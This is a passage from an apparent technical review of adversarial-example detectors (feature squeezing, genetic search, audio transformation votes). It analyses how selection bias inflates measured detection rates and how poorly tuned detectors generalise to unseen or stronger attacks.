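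Rajaratnam and colleagues then merged all six in four ways:

- A majority vote raises an alarm when at least three of the six transformations change the word, so a tie counts as an attack.
- A learned vote uses labelled examples to choose how many changes should be enough. The best number turned out to be two.
- The maximum rule copies feature squeezing by taking the largest L1 distance between the model's answers, but it sets the threshold on labelled examples from both groups.
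- Tree-based classifiers learn a series of yes-or-no questions about the model's probabilities. One version sees 12 numbers, each the total change in one class across the six transformations. The other sees all 84 probabilities, 12 for the original recording and 12 for each copy.

They trained the learned rules on 900 adversarial and 900 ordinary recordings and tested all the merging rules on another 900 of each. The single transformations needed no training, so they tested those on 1,800 of each. The two groups were always the same size, so the false positive rates in the last column can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

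| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 93.7% | 70.7% | 0.806 | 4.8% |
| AAC | 95.0% | 81.2% | 0.876 | 4.3% |
| Band-pass filter | 97.3% | 40.6% | 0.573 | 1.1% |
| Panning and lengthening | 95.8% | 82.4% | 0.886 | 3.6% |
| Opus | 94.5% | 81.8% | 0.877 | 4.8% |
| Speex | 93.7% | 88.5% | 0.910 | 6.0% |
| Majority vote | 96.1% | 88.1% | 0.919 | 3.6% |
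| Learned vote | 93.5% | 91.2% | 0.924 | 6.3% |
| Maximum L1 distance | 76.9% | 92.4% | 0.840 | 27.8% |
| Random forest, 12 numbers | 79.3% | 87.0% | 0.830 | 22.7% |
| Random forest, 84 numbers | 86.7% | 94.4% | 0.904 | 14.5% |
| Adaptive boosting, 12 numbers | 83.5% | 81.8% | 0.827 | 16.2% |
| Adaptive boosting, 84 numbers | 86.7% | 93.0% | 0.898 | 14.3% |
| Extreme gradient boosting, 12 numbers | 83.0% | 84.2% | 0.836 | 17.2% |
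| Extreme gradient boosting, 84 numbers | 88.3% | 94.4% | 0.913 | 12.5% |

The learned vote has the highest F1, but it beats Speex alone by only 0.014. It catches 2.7 percentage points more attacks than Speex at nearly the same false positive rate. The majority vote catches about as many attacks as Speex and raises fewer false alarms.

The maximum rule does badly here mainly because it raises false alarms on more than a quarter of ordinary recordings. This may be due to the threshold rather than the rule itself. Rajaratnam and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the most information about which group a recording belonged to, whereas Xu and colleagues aimed for a 5% false positive rate. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but caught fewer attacks, and the published figures don't show which merging rule would perform best at the same false positive rate.

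The trees with 84 inputs have higher recall than the learned vote but raise roughly twice as many false alarms. Rajaratnam and colleagues suggest that 1,800 training examples may be too few for so many inputs, and that trees might outperform the vote with more data. They also expect trees to perform worse than votes across different types of attack, because trees depend more on their training data. That is plausible, but they tested only one attack, so they have no direct evidence for it.

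They did find a sign of what their detectors rely on. The attack had shifted the average frequency of the original recordings by 1,176 Hz in the examples that the learned vote caught and by 988 Hz in those it missed. They take this to mean that the missed examples have more of their changes at the lower frequencies of human speech, where a filter or speech codec can't remove much without damaging the words. If so, the six transformations share a weakness that can't be fixed by changing how their votes are counted.

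### Recent work on choosing or learning

Recent detectors similar to these tend to use hand-picked transformations and learn other parts of the detector. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) applies a hand-picked set of random changes to each image, including flips, warps, brightness changes, motion blur and JPEG compression. It summarises the effect on the model's output in five scores, such as the share of altered copies for which the top answer changes. A classifier then combines the scores, much as AdvJudge does, but also estimates the uncertainty of its decision. A second network tries to identify the type of attack directly from the image.

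Boughdiri and colleagues use a wider range of attacks than Liu and colleagues. Besides FGSM and PGD, they include adversarial patches (conspicuous patterns confined to a small area), changes to attributes such as texture, and geometric distortions. Their system achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.921 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. However, the main test covers the same five kinds of attack that the system learns to recognise.

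Random sampling is an alternative to searching for a sequence. SAFER, the method in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), randomly draws sequences of up to three operations, and each sequence must include at least one smoothing or frequency filter. It uses the agreement between the transformed copies of an input to judge how far to trust a prediction while the model adapts to new data, not to detect attacks. But it shows how a designer can set a general rule for what a sequence should contain instead of searching for the one that works best on a list of attacks.

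Researchers who build detectors without input transformations must also decide whether to rely on known attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses adversarial examples to select informative features inside models that handle both images and text. Its detector reached an F1 of around 0.8 with only 10 adversarial examples and 800 clean images. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) fits its detector on ordinary inputs alone. The detector measures how an input's representation changes from one layer of the model to the next. The paper argues that detectors that need adversarial examples for training may not generalise to unseen attacks.

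Feature squeezing often serves as a baseline for newer methods, sometimes in a reduced form. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses only the 2×2 median filter, with a threshold that allows false alarms on 20% of the training images. A newer method that beats this baseline hasn't necessarily beaten the combinations that Xu and colleagues chose. The same paper describes a rival approach, MetaDetect, which trains on many small detection tasks drawn from different types of attack so that it learns to generalise across attacks.

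### What a more flexible choice gains and risks

The methods differ greatly in how much they leave to the known attacks.

| Method | What the known attacks decide | Room for choice |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Transformations and their settings | At most 78 combinations on each colour dataset |
| Genetic search | Operations, their order and repetition, and the decision range, separately for each attack | 64 strings on MNIST, 4,096 with four three-bit operations |
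| AdvJudge | How to merge nine scores | 13,185 adjustable weights |
| Learned audio vote | Number of votes needed | 6 possible values |
| Audio trees | How to merge 12 or 84 numbers | Many possible trees |

Adding combinations to the list of candidates cannot lower the best score on the examples used for choosing, but the chosen combination may do worse on new examples. The added combinations may include one that detects attacks better in general, but they also include more that happen to suit the examples used for choosing.

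The audio results illustrate this trade-off. Trees with 84 inputs can detect patterns that a vote count can't, such as a change in one class after one kind of compression. Yet on new recordings, even those from the same attack, none of the trees had a higher F1 than a rule with one learned number.

All three studies held out some examples for testing, but those examples came from the same attacks as the rest, so the tests couldn't show whether a detector would work against other attacks. The sequences that Gupta and colleagues tuned on FGSM worked well against its iterative variants but failed against CW and DeepFool.

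The number of options is only a rough guide to how heavily a detector depends on the known attacks. The genetic search has far fewer options than a neural network has weights, but it chooses a new sequence for every attack, so each sequence can rely entirely on the traits of one attack. AdvJudge has to find a single rule that works for three attacks, which excludes some of the narrowest solutions. It can still learn that a particular pattern of nine scores marks an ordinary image when this is true only of the attacks and settings in its training set. The learned vote has the least room to overfit in this way, because it learns only its threshold of two from the attack. But Rajaratnam and colleagues still had to choose the six transformations that vote, and an attack that survives most of them will defeat the vote however carefully they set the threshold.

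## How much can picking the best of many combinations inflate its measured detection rate?

A measured detection rate depends partly on which examples happen to be in the test. A combination that would catch 80% of all the adversarial examples a given set of attacks could produce might catch 76 or 85 of a random sample of 100, because the standard deviation of the measured rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. These errors average out to zero if the designer picked the combination in advance. But if the designer picked it because it scored highest on the test, its measured rate tends to be too high, because combinations that got lucky on the sample are more likely to be picked.

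Suppose a designer compares several combinations that all have a true detection rate of 80%, and tests each one on its own sample of 100 examples. With two combinations, the winner scores about 82% on average. With ten combinations it scores about 86%, and with 89 combinations it scores about 89%. But the winner will still catch 80% of new examples. The selection bias is how much the winner's measured rate exceeds its true rate. With 400 examples per combination, the noise halves, and the winner of ten scores about 83%.

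### Why the winner's score is too high

The same thing happens when some combinations really are better than others. Call the true rate of combination k p_k and its measured rate p̂_k, which equals p_k on average. Let w be the combination with the highest measured rate. Its score is at least as high as the score of the truly best combination, which averages max p_k. Its true rate can't be higher than max p_k. Writing E for an average over repeated samples,

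E[p̂_w] ≥ max p_k ≥ E[p_w].

On average, the winner's score is therefore too high, or at best correct. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) makes the same point about statistical models, where an estimate that is unbiased for every candidate becomes optimistic for the one an analyst selects.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of selection in randomised experiments, found that the bias was largest with small samples, noisy measurements and near-ties, and small when one option was clearly ahead. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) shows that the bias also grows with the number of candidates, and adds that it is likely to compound over a series of choices even if each choice contributes little. This matters when a designer builds a combination by adding one transformation at a time and keeping whichever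 addition scores best.

*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) measured the effect on a standard classifier with only two settings to tune. They estimated its error rate on 13 datasets using two methods. In the first, they chose the settings once, using all the data, and then repeatedly split the same data into training and test parts. In the second, they chose the settings afresh for each split without looking at the test part. The first method gave a lower error rate on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. The largest gap was on a breast cancer dataset, where the error rate was 26.3% with the first method and 27.5% with the second.

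Luck can also make a designer choose a worse candidate. Cawley and Talbot tried a more flexible version of their classifier, with a separate setting for each input feature. It includes the simpler version as a special case, so with ideal settings it could never do worse. On the "heart" dataset, the flexible version did better than the simpler one on the score used to choose settings (37.0 versus 42.6, where lower is better), but its error rate on test data was higher (22.8% versus 16.7%).

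### Five extra examples on CIFAR-10

Xu and colleagues published detection rates for feature squeezing, not counts, so the counts in the table below are reconstructed from those rates. The rates for each attack indicate how many examples it contributed. On CIFAR-10, for example, different detectors caught 0.063, 0.083, 0.188 and 0.208 of the FGSM examples, which fits 3, 4, 9 and 10 out of 48. The counts summed across attacks match the published overall rates.

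| Dataset | Successful examples | Caught by best single transformation | Caught by winning combination | Net gain | Attacks behind the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 433 | 391 | 425 | 34 | CW0 (34) |
| CIFAR-10 | 543 | 454 | 459 | 5 | DeepFool (3), FGSM (1), CW2 (1) |
| ImageNet | 434 | 354 | 373 | 19 | BIM (10), FGSM (4), DeepFool (3), CW∞ (1), CW2 (1) |

A sign test can check whether a gain this size might be due to chance. It uses only the examples on which the two detectors disagree. The most favourable case for the combination on CIFAR-10 is that it caught five examples that median smoothing missed and missed none that median smoothing caught. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either detector, the chance that all five would favour the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

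If the combination lost one example and gained six, the result is weaker still (p = 0.125). The combination could lose examples because its threshold is slightly higher than median smoothing's, 1.1402 compared with 1.1296. But a lost example would have to score between those two values after median smoothing and no more than 1.1402 after the other two transformations, so there can't be many.

The test also assumes that someone chose the two detectors before seeing the results, but this combination was the best of "several". The simplest correction multiplies p by the number of comparisons. If Xu and colleagues tried five combinations, the corrected p is 0.31. The CIFAR-10 results therefore give little reason to believe that the combination catches more of these attacks than median smoothing alone.

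The MNIST gain is far too large to explain this way. If the combination lost no examples, p is about 1 in 9 billion, and no plausible correction for choosing among four pairs would change the conclusion. All 34 extra detections came from the two versions of CW0, the attack that 1-bit rounding handles worst. The ImageNet gain of 19 also looks too large for chance, although the combination's low threshold there may account for part of it.

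Selection can inflate a combination's score even when that score is far above the best single transformation's. The size of the bias depends on how close the other combinations' scores were, which is unknown. On MNIST the bias could only be small, because a score near 100% is less noisy. The standard deviation of a measured rate of 98.15% on 433 independent examples is about 0.65 percentage points, compared with 1.55 for the winning combination on CIFAR-10.

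### A limit that holds for every combination at once

It is possible to limit the inflation without knowing how the losers scored. Hoeffding's inequality does this for a single combination that the designer fixed in advance. If the n test examples are independent, the probability that the measured rate is wrong by t or more satisfies

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

With K combinations, the probability that at least one measurement is wrong by that much is no greater than the sum of the K separate probabilities, or 2Ke^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives

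t = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured rate is then within t of its true rate, including the rate of whichever combination is picked.

On CIFAR-10, the 78 combinations of at least two types of transformation and the 11 single transformations give K = 89. With n = 543 and δ = 0.05, the margin of error t is about 8.7 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for one combination fixed in advance, so the search adds about three points. On these assumptions, the measured rate of 84.53% is compatible with a true rate as low as about 76%.

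The number of combinations has little effect on t because it appears inside a logarithm. If the designer could also combine several settings of the same type, the 11 settings would allow 2,047 combinations, but t would rise only to 10.2 points. Sample size matters more, since four times as many independent examples would halve t.

The bound covers all 89 candidates together, so it holds for whatever number "several" refers to and for any order in which Xu and colleagues tried them.

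### Why the true inflation is probably much smaller

The 8.7 points are a worst case, not an estimate of the bias. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true rate, including 50%, where measurements are noisiest. For a single combination with a rate near 84.5%, the usual approximate 95% margin is about 3.0 points, roughly half the 5.8 points from Hoeffding's inequality.

The bound also adds up the risks of error for the 89 candidates as if no two errors could occur together, but in practice they overlap. Of the 78 combinations, 29 include 2×2 median smoothing, the strongest single transformation, and probably flag many of the same examples. If a sample happens to contain many examples that median smoothing catches, all 29 scores will tend to be too high together, and choosing among them will add little further inflation.

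Picking the best candidate inflates its measured detection rate less when the candidates agree on most examples. Suppose the winning combination and median smoothing by itself have the same true detection rate and disagree on exactly five of the 543 examples. Picking whichever scores higher would inflate its measured rate by about 0.17 percentage points on average. If their results were independent, the inflation would average about 0.88 points.

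In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found this kind of overlap among 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. By accounting for this similarity, they could guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many models on the same test set.

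Language model leaderboards give a better idea of the bias's likely size. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Sikun Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck had raised the top score on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of the test questions, ranked the models again, and compared each new winner's score on the sample with its score on the full set. After scaling the difference to the full number of questions, they estimated the inflation at 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

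One of those benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 programming tasks, close to the 543 CIFAR-10 examples. The top two of 173 models scored 79.2%, with an estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues also ran a simulation based on this benchmark, with known true scores, and found an average inflation of 1.41 points. Feature squeezing had fewer candidates, and many of them were probably more alike than competing language models are. Inflation of about one point or less is therefore plausible on CIFAR-10, but even one point is more than the winning combination's 0.92-point lead over median smoothing.

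### Many examples, few photographs

Both the bound and the sign test assume independent examples, but the 543 successful CIFAR-10 examples came from at most 100 photographs, an average of more than five per photograph.

Statisticians often handle such clusters by replacing n with a smaller effective number,

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of examples per photograph and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two examples from the same photograph. With m = 5.43 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the 543 examples carry about as much information as 288 independent ones. Using 288 in the bound gives a rough margin of 11.9 points instead of 8.7. In the extreme case, where every version of a photograph meets the same fate, the effective number is 100 and the margin is 20.2 points. Xu and colleagues don't report ρ, so the right figure is unknown.

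The five extra detections on CIFAR-10 may not be independent either. The three DeepFool examples must come from three different photographs, because DeepFool produced only one example per photograph. The FGSM and CW2 examples could come from those same photographs. If they did, the combination had an advantage on only three photographs, and the sign test gives p = 0.25. On MNIST, one version of CW0 accounts for 18 of the 34 extra detections, so the 34 come from at least 18 different digit images. If the combination did worse on none of the images, p is still below 0.00001.

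### When earlier results shape the list of candidates

The bound also requires that the list of 89 candidates not depend on the test examples. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain why in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). A holdout set is data that an analyst sets aside to test a finished model. If the analyst tests a fixed list of models on it and reports the best, correcting for the length of the list is enough. But if the analyst uses each result to decide what to try next, the later models contain information about the holdout set, and that correction no longer works.

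Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label of +1 or −1. The features contained no information about the labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They then simulated an analyst who found the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, picked the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set, and let each one vote on the label. The resulting classifier had a measured accuracy of over 63% on the holdout set.

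Each of the 500 features had only a tiny accidental correlation with the holdout labels, but the vote added these correlations together. A designer could inflate a detection rate in a similar way by checking many transformations on a test set, combining those that did well, and reporting the combination's rate on the same set. Xu and colleagues measured single transformations and combinations on the same half of their data, but they combined at most three transformations, which let far fewer accidental correlations add up. The bound covers their choice if they settled on their 11 settings before looking at that half, but if they added settings such as 13-3-2 after seeing how others performed, 89 is too low a count of the options they searched.

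In theory, choices that depend on earlier results can greatly inflate a holdout score. Mania and colleagues note that k such choices can bias the score by as much as about √(k/n), compared with √(ln k / n) for a fixed list. With k = 89 and n = 543, these values are 0.40 and 0.09. In practice the bias is often small. When other researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, they found little or no overfitting from years of reuse, and the models that had done better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. But the original sets contain 50,000 and 10,000 test images, which give much more protection against overfitting than a detector designer's 543 examples from 100 photographs.

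### What more examples can't fix

A designer can make selection bias as small as the available computing time allows. To reduce the CIFAR-10 bound from 8.7 points to one, Xu and colleagues would have needed about 40,900 independent examples, each from a different photograph. At the average time their attacks took per example, their computer would have needed about 55 days to produce them.

All those examples would still have come from the same eleven attack variants in the same proportions. The true rate p_k is the rate against that mixture, and the bound applies only to it. Changing the proportions of these attacks can greatly change the rate. The winning CIFAR-10 combination caught 459 of 543 examples overall but only 10 of the 48 FGSM examples, so the detection rate against an attacker who used only FGSM would be about 21%, not 84.53%. More examples from the eleven variants would make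 both figures more precise, but they wouldn't show the rate against a different attack.

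## Does a combination tuned on some attacks detect others?

A combination tuned on some attacks usually detects similar ones. It can miss most examples from an attack that works differently, or from a stronger setting of an attack it was tuned on. This happens even with a static attacker, who ignores the detector.

A chosen combination may detect few examples of an unseen attack for either of two reasons. The choice may have been overfitted to the known attacks, meaning that another candidate would have caught the new attack but results on the known attacks didn't favor it. Or every candidate may fail, so a different choice from the same list wouldn't have helped. Telling the two apart requires results for the rejected candidates on the unseen attack.

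### Hiding one family of attacks from feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues published the detection rate of every single transformation against every attack, so their choice can be repeated with some attacks hidden. The exercise below groups the attacks by distance measure into L∞ (FGSM, BIM and CW∞), L2 (DeepFool and CW2) and L0 (CW0 and JSMA). The transformation that detects the most examples from two of these families is then judged by its published detection rate on the third. The thresholds come from legitimate images alone, so hiding a family affects only the choice of transformation. The exercise can't cover combinations, because there are no published results for the losing ones.

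The percentages come from counts reconstructed from the published rates. The last column gives the highest rate that any single transformation achieved against the hidden family.

| Dataset | Hidden family | Chosen transformation | Rate on known attacks | Rate on hidden family | Best available rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L0 | 1-bit depth | 99.6% | 73.2% | 96.1% |
| MNIST | L∞ | 2×2 median | 93.7% | 77.0% | 99.4% |
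| MNIST | L2 | 1-bit depth | 87.3% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 2×2 median | 77.8% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 2×2 median | 91.3% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 2×2 median | 81.5% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| ImageNet | L0 | 2×2 median | 76.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 2×2 median | 92.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| ImageNet | L2 | 2×2 median | 78.7% | 87.7% | 87.7% |

On MNIST the choice does overfit. With the L0 attacks hidden and only L∞ and L2 attacks known, 1-bit rounding catches 279 of the 280 known examples. But it catches only 55.6% and 56.3% of the two hidden sets of CW0 examples, while 3×3 median smoothing would have caught 88.9% and 100%.

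The distance measure doesn't fully predict which attacks will evade detection. JSMA is an L0 attack too, yet 1-bit rounding detects every JSMA example. One likely reason is that, as Xu and colleagues note, the model often misclassifies JSMA examples with low confidence. Rounding can easily shift an uncertain prediction by more than the detection threshold, which is only 0.0005 for 1-bit rounding on MNIST.

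With the L∞ attacks hidden, 2×2 median smoothing detects 239 of the remaining adversarial examples and 3×3 median smoothing detects 237. If 3×3 smoothing had detected three more, it would have been chosen instead, and the detection rate on the L∞ attacks would have been 56.7% rather than 77.0%. Chance in the sample can therefore decide between two filters that perform almost equally on the known attacks but very differently on the hidden ones.

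Choosing a transformation based on only one family of attacks can hurt detection of other attacks more. On the L0 attacks alone, 3×3 median smoothing has the highest detection rate, 96.1%, but it detects only 10.6% of the BIM examples, compared with 97.9% for 1-bit rounding.

The choice is much more stable on the two colour datasets. Median smoothing with a 2×2 window is chosen whichever attack family is hidden, and also when only one family is known. No other single transformation detects the hidden family better, so the choice of a single transformation shows no sign of overfitting.

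A stable choice can still miss other attacks. A CIFAR-10 designer who knew only the six variants of Carlini and Wagner's attacks would have picked 2×2 median smoothing, which catches 298 of their 301 examples (99%). It catches only 9 of 48 FGSM examples (18.8%) and 22 of 40 BIM examples (55%). None of the other ten transformations catches more of either, so the problem is the list of candidates. Adding FGSM to the known attacks would have exposed the weakness but not fixed it.

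The ImageNet choice also becomes unstable when the designer knows only one attack instead of a family. 5-bit rounding detects the most CW2 examples aimed at the next class, 45 of 47, while each version of non-local means detects 44 and 2×2 median smoothing detects 42. But 5-bit rounding detects only one of the 45 BIM examples, compared with 19 for median smoothing.

These figures come from about 50 examples per attack, and every attack started from the same 100 images, so the exercise tests whether a choice carries over to new attacks but not to new images. Small differences may be due to chance, but the large ones on MNIST are not. For example, 1-bit rounding detects 52 of 93 CW0 examples, while 3×3 median smoothing detects 88.

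### A sequence tuned on FGSM alone

Gupta and colleagues tested this directly by taking the sequence of image operations that their genetic search had found for FGSM and applying it to other attacks. For most of those attacks, they also published results for a sequence tuned on the attack itself. The table gives both F1 scores, with a dash where no figure was published.

| Attack | MNIST, tuned on FGSM | MNIST, tuned on this attack | CIFAR-10, tuned on FGSM | CIFAR-10, tuned on this attack |
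|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| BIM | 0.93 | – | 0.92 | – |
| PGD | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| MBIM | 0.99 | – | 0.98 | – |
| HopSkipJump | 0.70 | 0.97 | – | – |
| JSMA | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| DeepFool | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| CW | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

On ImageNet, Gupta and colleagues tested the sequence tuned on FGSM against only one other attack, JSMA. Its F1 score was 0.86 on FGSM but 0.52 on JSMA, where a sequence tuned on JSMA scored 0.79.

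F1 makes the failures look milder than they are. If a test has equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary images, a detector with detection rate r and false positive rate f has

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f).

Since recall can't exceed 1, an F1 of 0.98 on FGSM requires a false positive rate of at most about 5%, even allowing for rounding. If the false positive rate stayed within that limit in the other MNIST tests, the detector caught only about 22–23% of the CW examples, where its F1 was 0.36, and about 26–27% of the DeepFool examples. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives about 16–17% for CW and 19–20% for DeepFool.

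The failures come from overfitting to the known attack. The gaps are too large to be chance, since even the smallest test would have had about 62 adversarial images (a quarter of 250), which puts the standard deviation of a detection rate near 23% at about 5 percentage points. The operations themselves aren't the cause either, because the search found sequences of the same operations that worked well against CW and DeepFool.

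The sequence works against three unseen attacks, BIM, PGD and MBIM, but all three are closely related to FGSM. BIM and PGD repeat FGSM's step many times, and MBIM adds momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next. All four attacks use the sign of the gradient and change each pixel by at most the same ε, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

The search results also suggest that this detector responds similarly to these attacks. The same sequence (sharpen, sharpen, blur, adaptive smoothing) performed best against PGD on CIFAR-10 and FGSM on ImageNet. Gupta and colleagues found a single sequence (blur, adaptive smoothing, pixelation) that works against all four attacks.

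DeepFool and CW minimise the change they make, so they leave fainter traces. This probably put their difference images outside the range that the detector learned from FGSM. HopSkipJump works differently, by querying the model and using only its predicted label. The detector did somewhat better against HopSkipJump, but its F1 of 0.70 is still far below the 0.97 of a sequence tuned on that attack.

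Gupta and colleagues' transfer results don't support their claim that the method can defend against completely unknown attacks. They concede that the FGSM sequence did badly on some attacks because those attacks were of a different type, but a defence against unknown attacks has to handle different types. A set of several sequences might detect more attacks, but it would have to include one that happens to suit the new attack.

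### The same attacks at stronger settings

An attack method can also count as unseen when only its settings change, because the examples used to choose a combination were made with particular settings. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, tested the best-performing feature squeezing combinations for MNIST and CIFAR-10 against stronger versions of attacks that Xu and colleagues had used. They kept the same models and thresholds and attacked 100 random test images from each dataset.

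For CW2, they raised κ (kappa), the setting that controls how far the attack pushes an image into the wrong class. A classifier calculates a raw score for each class, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. Once the wrong class's logit leads every other class's by κ, the attack gains nothing by widening the lead. A lead of κ makes the wrong class e^κ times as probable as the runner-up. At κ = 10, the value in the feature squeezing experiments, the wrong class is already about 22,000 times as probable.

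The model is therefore almost certain at κ = 10, and a higher κ can barely raise its probability for the wrong class. But a larger lead in the logits can keep the example misclassified after a transformation. In an invented case with two classes, median smoothing shifts the difference between the logits by 15 in favour of the correct class. If the wrong class led by 10, it now trails by 5, so the model switches to the correct class with over 99% confidence and the disagreement score is about 1.99. If the wrong class led by 40, it still leads by 25, so the probabilities barely change and the score is close to 0, even though the logits shifted by the same amount.

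Sharma and Chen also tested EAD, an attack that generalises CW2. Besides the L2 distance, it penalises the L1 distance, which is the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes. For a target class t, it minimises

c·f(x, t) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂²,

where x₀ is the original image, x is the altered one, f measures how far the attack still is from the required lead, and c and β set the balance between the three terms. With β = 0, EAD becomes CW2.

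The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the joint detector. The attacks used either the same two kinds of target class as in the feature squeezing experiments or no target.

| Dataset | κ | CW2 untargeted | CW2 next | CW2 least likely | EAD untargeted | EAD next | EAD least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 7 | 7 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15 | 10 | 24 | 80 | 65 | 78 |
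| MNIST | 30 | 64 | 67 | 91 | 95 | 97 | 93 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87 | 97 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 46 | 10 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78 | 51 | 6 | 78 | 51 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96 | 98 | 94 | 94 | 96 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At κ = 10, no targeted CW2 attack succeeds on either dataset, which agrees with the 100% detection rate that Xu and colleagues reported for those attacks. By κ = 40 on MNIST and κ = 50 on CIFAR-10, nearly all succeed.

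On CIFAR-10, 32% of untargeted CW2 attacks succeed with κ still at 10. Xu and colleagues had run CW2 only with a target class. Allowing any wrong class was enough to produce this success rate, and the average change was smaller (an L2 distance of 0.27, compared with 0.37 when the target was the next class and 0.45 when it was the least likely class). The untargeted attack probably leads to a class that resembles the correct one, so the transformed picture may resemble it too.

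Raising κ makes the changes to the image larger. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance of the untargeted CW2 examples rises from 0.27 at κ = 10 to 1.42 at κ = 50 and 2.83 at κ = 70. The largest change to any pixel rises, on average, from about 3% of the brightness range to 13% and then 24%. These successes would matter less if the changes became obvious to people.

Sharma and Chen inspected random samples of untargeted EAD images by eye, with κ up to 30 on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, and found minimal distortion. At those settings, 95% of the untargeted EAD attacks succeeded on MNIST and 94% on CIFAR-10, so the detector fails almost completely even without more visible distortion. The perfect success rates at κ = 70 involve larger changes than the images they displayed, and they say that distortion is more apparent in targeted examples.

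They also strengthened BIM, which they call I-FGSM, by raising ε. On CIFAR-10, every untargeted attack succeeded at an ε of 0.07, nearly nine times the 0.008 used in the feature squeezing experiments, and they judged the distortion minimal. On MNIST, the untargeted attack reached 100% success only when some pixels changed by about 90% of the brightness range, which visibly spoiled the digits. The MNIST combination therefore held up reasonably well against BIM when the changes were small enough for a person to overlook, but it failed against CW2 and EAD.

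None of these attacks contains a term for the detector, so the attacker is still static. An attacker could choose a high κ for reasons unrelated to the detector, such as making the examples work on more than one model.

Sharma and Chen tested only the winning combinations, so we can't tell from their results whether a different combination would have held up better. A larger lead in the logits should help an example survive almost any mild transformation, which suggests that most of the failure comes from a weakness shared by all the candidates. If the designers had tested at higher values of κ, they might have chosen a different combination, and they would certainly have reported a lower detection rate.

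### Tests against unseen attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often test detectors on attacks left out of training. The tests below are indirect evidence about choosing transformations, because in each of them the known attacks are used to train a classifier rather than to choose which transformations to combine. Only the first detector uses transformations.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that uses models that measure how well an image matches a text. The detector compares the image with 70 general descriptions of things such as animals, vehicles and food, and summarises the pattern of matches in 43 numbers. Two of these numbers measure how much the model's response changes across three copies of the image altered with small shifts, mild blur and slight changes in contrast. A small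 neural network then decides whether the image is adversarial.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the detector on PGD examples and tested it on four other attacks, using three datasets and three models. For each attack, the table averages their nine results and compares the average with that of detectors trained on that attack.

| Tested on | ROC-AUC when trained on the same attack | ROC-AUC when trained on PGD |
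|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.984 | 0.968 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.978 | 0.950 |
| CW2 | 0.981 | 0.945 |
| Flow | 0.996 | 0.928 |

AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that includes improved versions of PGD, and MI-FGSM is another name for MBIM. Flow is the least like PGD, because it bends the image slightly instead of changing the brightness of pixels in place. The losses are larger for attacks less like PGD, rising from 0.016 for AutoAttack to 0.068 for Flow. Although Flow is the easiest of the four attacks to detect when the detector has trained on it, it is the hardest to detect without that training.

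All 36 individual results are at least 0.90, which is well above chance and much better than the genetic search's results. But a small drop in ROC-AUC can mean a large increase in the error rate. For Flow, the probability that an ordinary image scores higher than an adversarial one rises from about 1 in 250 to 1 in 14.

The paper gives no detection rates at a fixed false positive rate for unseen attacks, but its tests on PGD give a rough idea of what the scores might mean. A reduced version of the detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.947 caught 74.1% of PGD attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, while the full version, with a ROC-AUC of 0.987, caught 92.85%. A score near 0.945 for an unseen attack could therefore mean that the detector misses about a quarter of that attack's examples at the same false positive rate.

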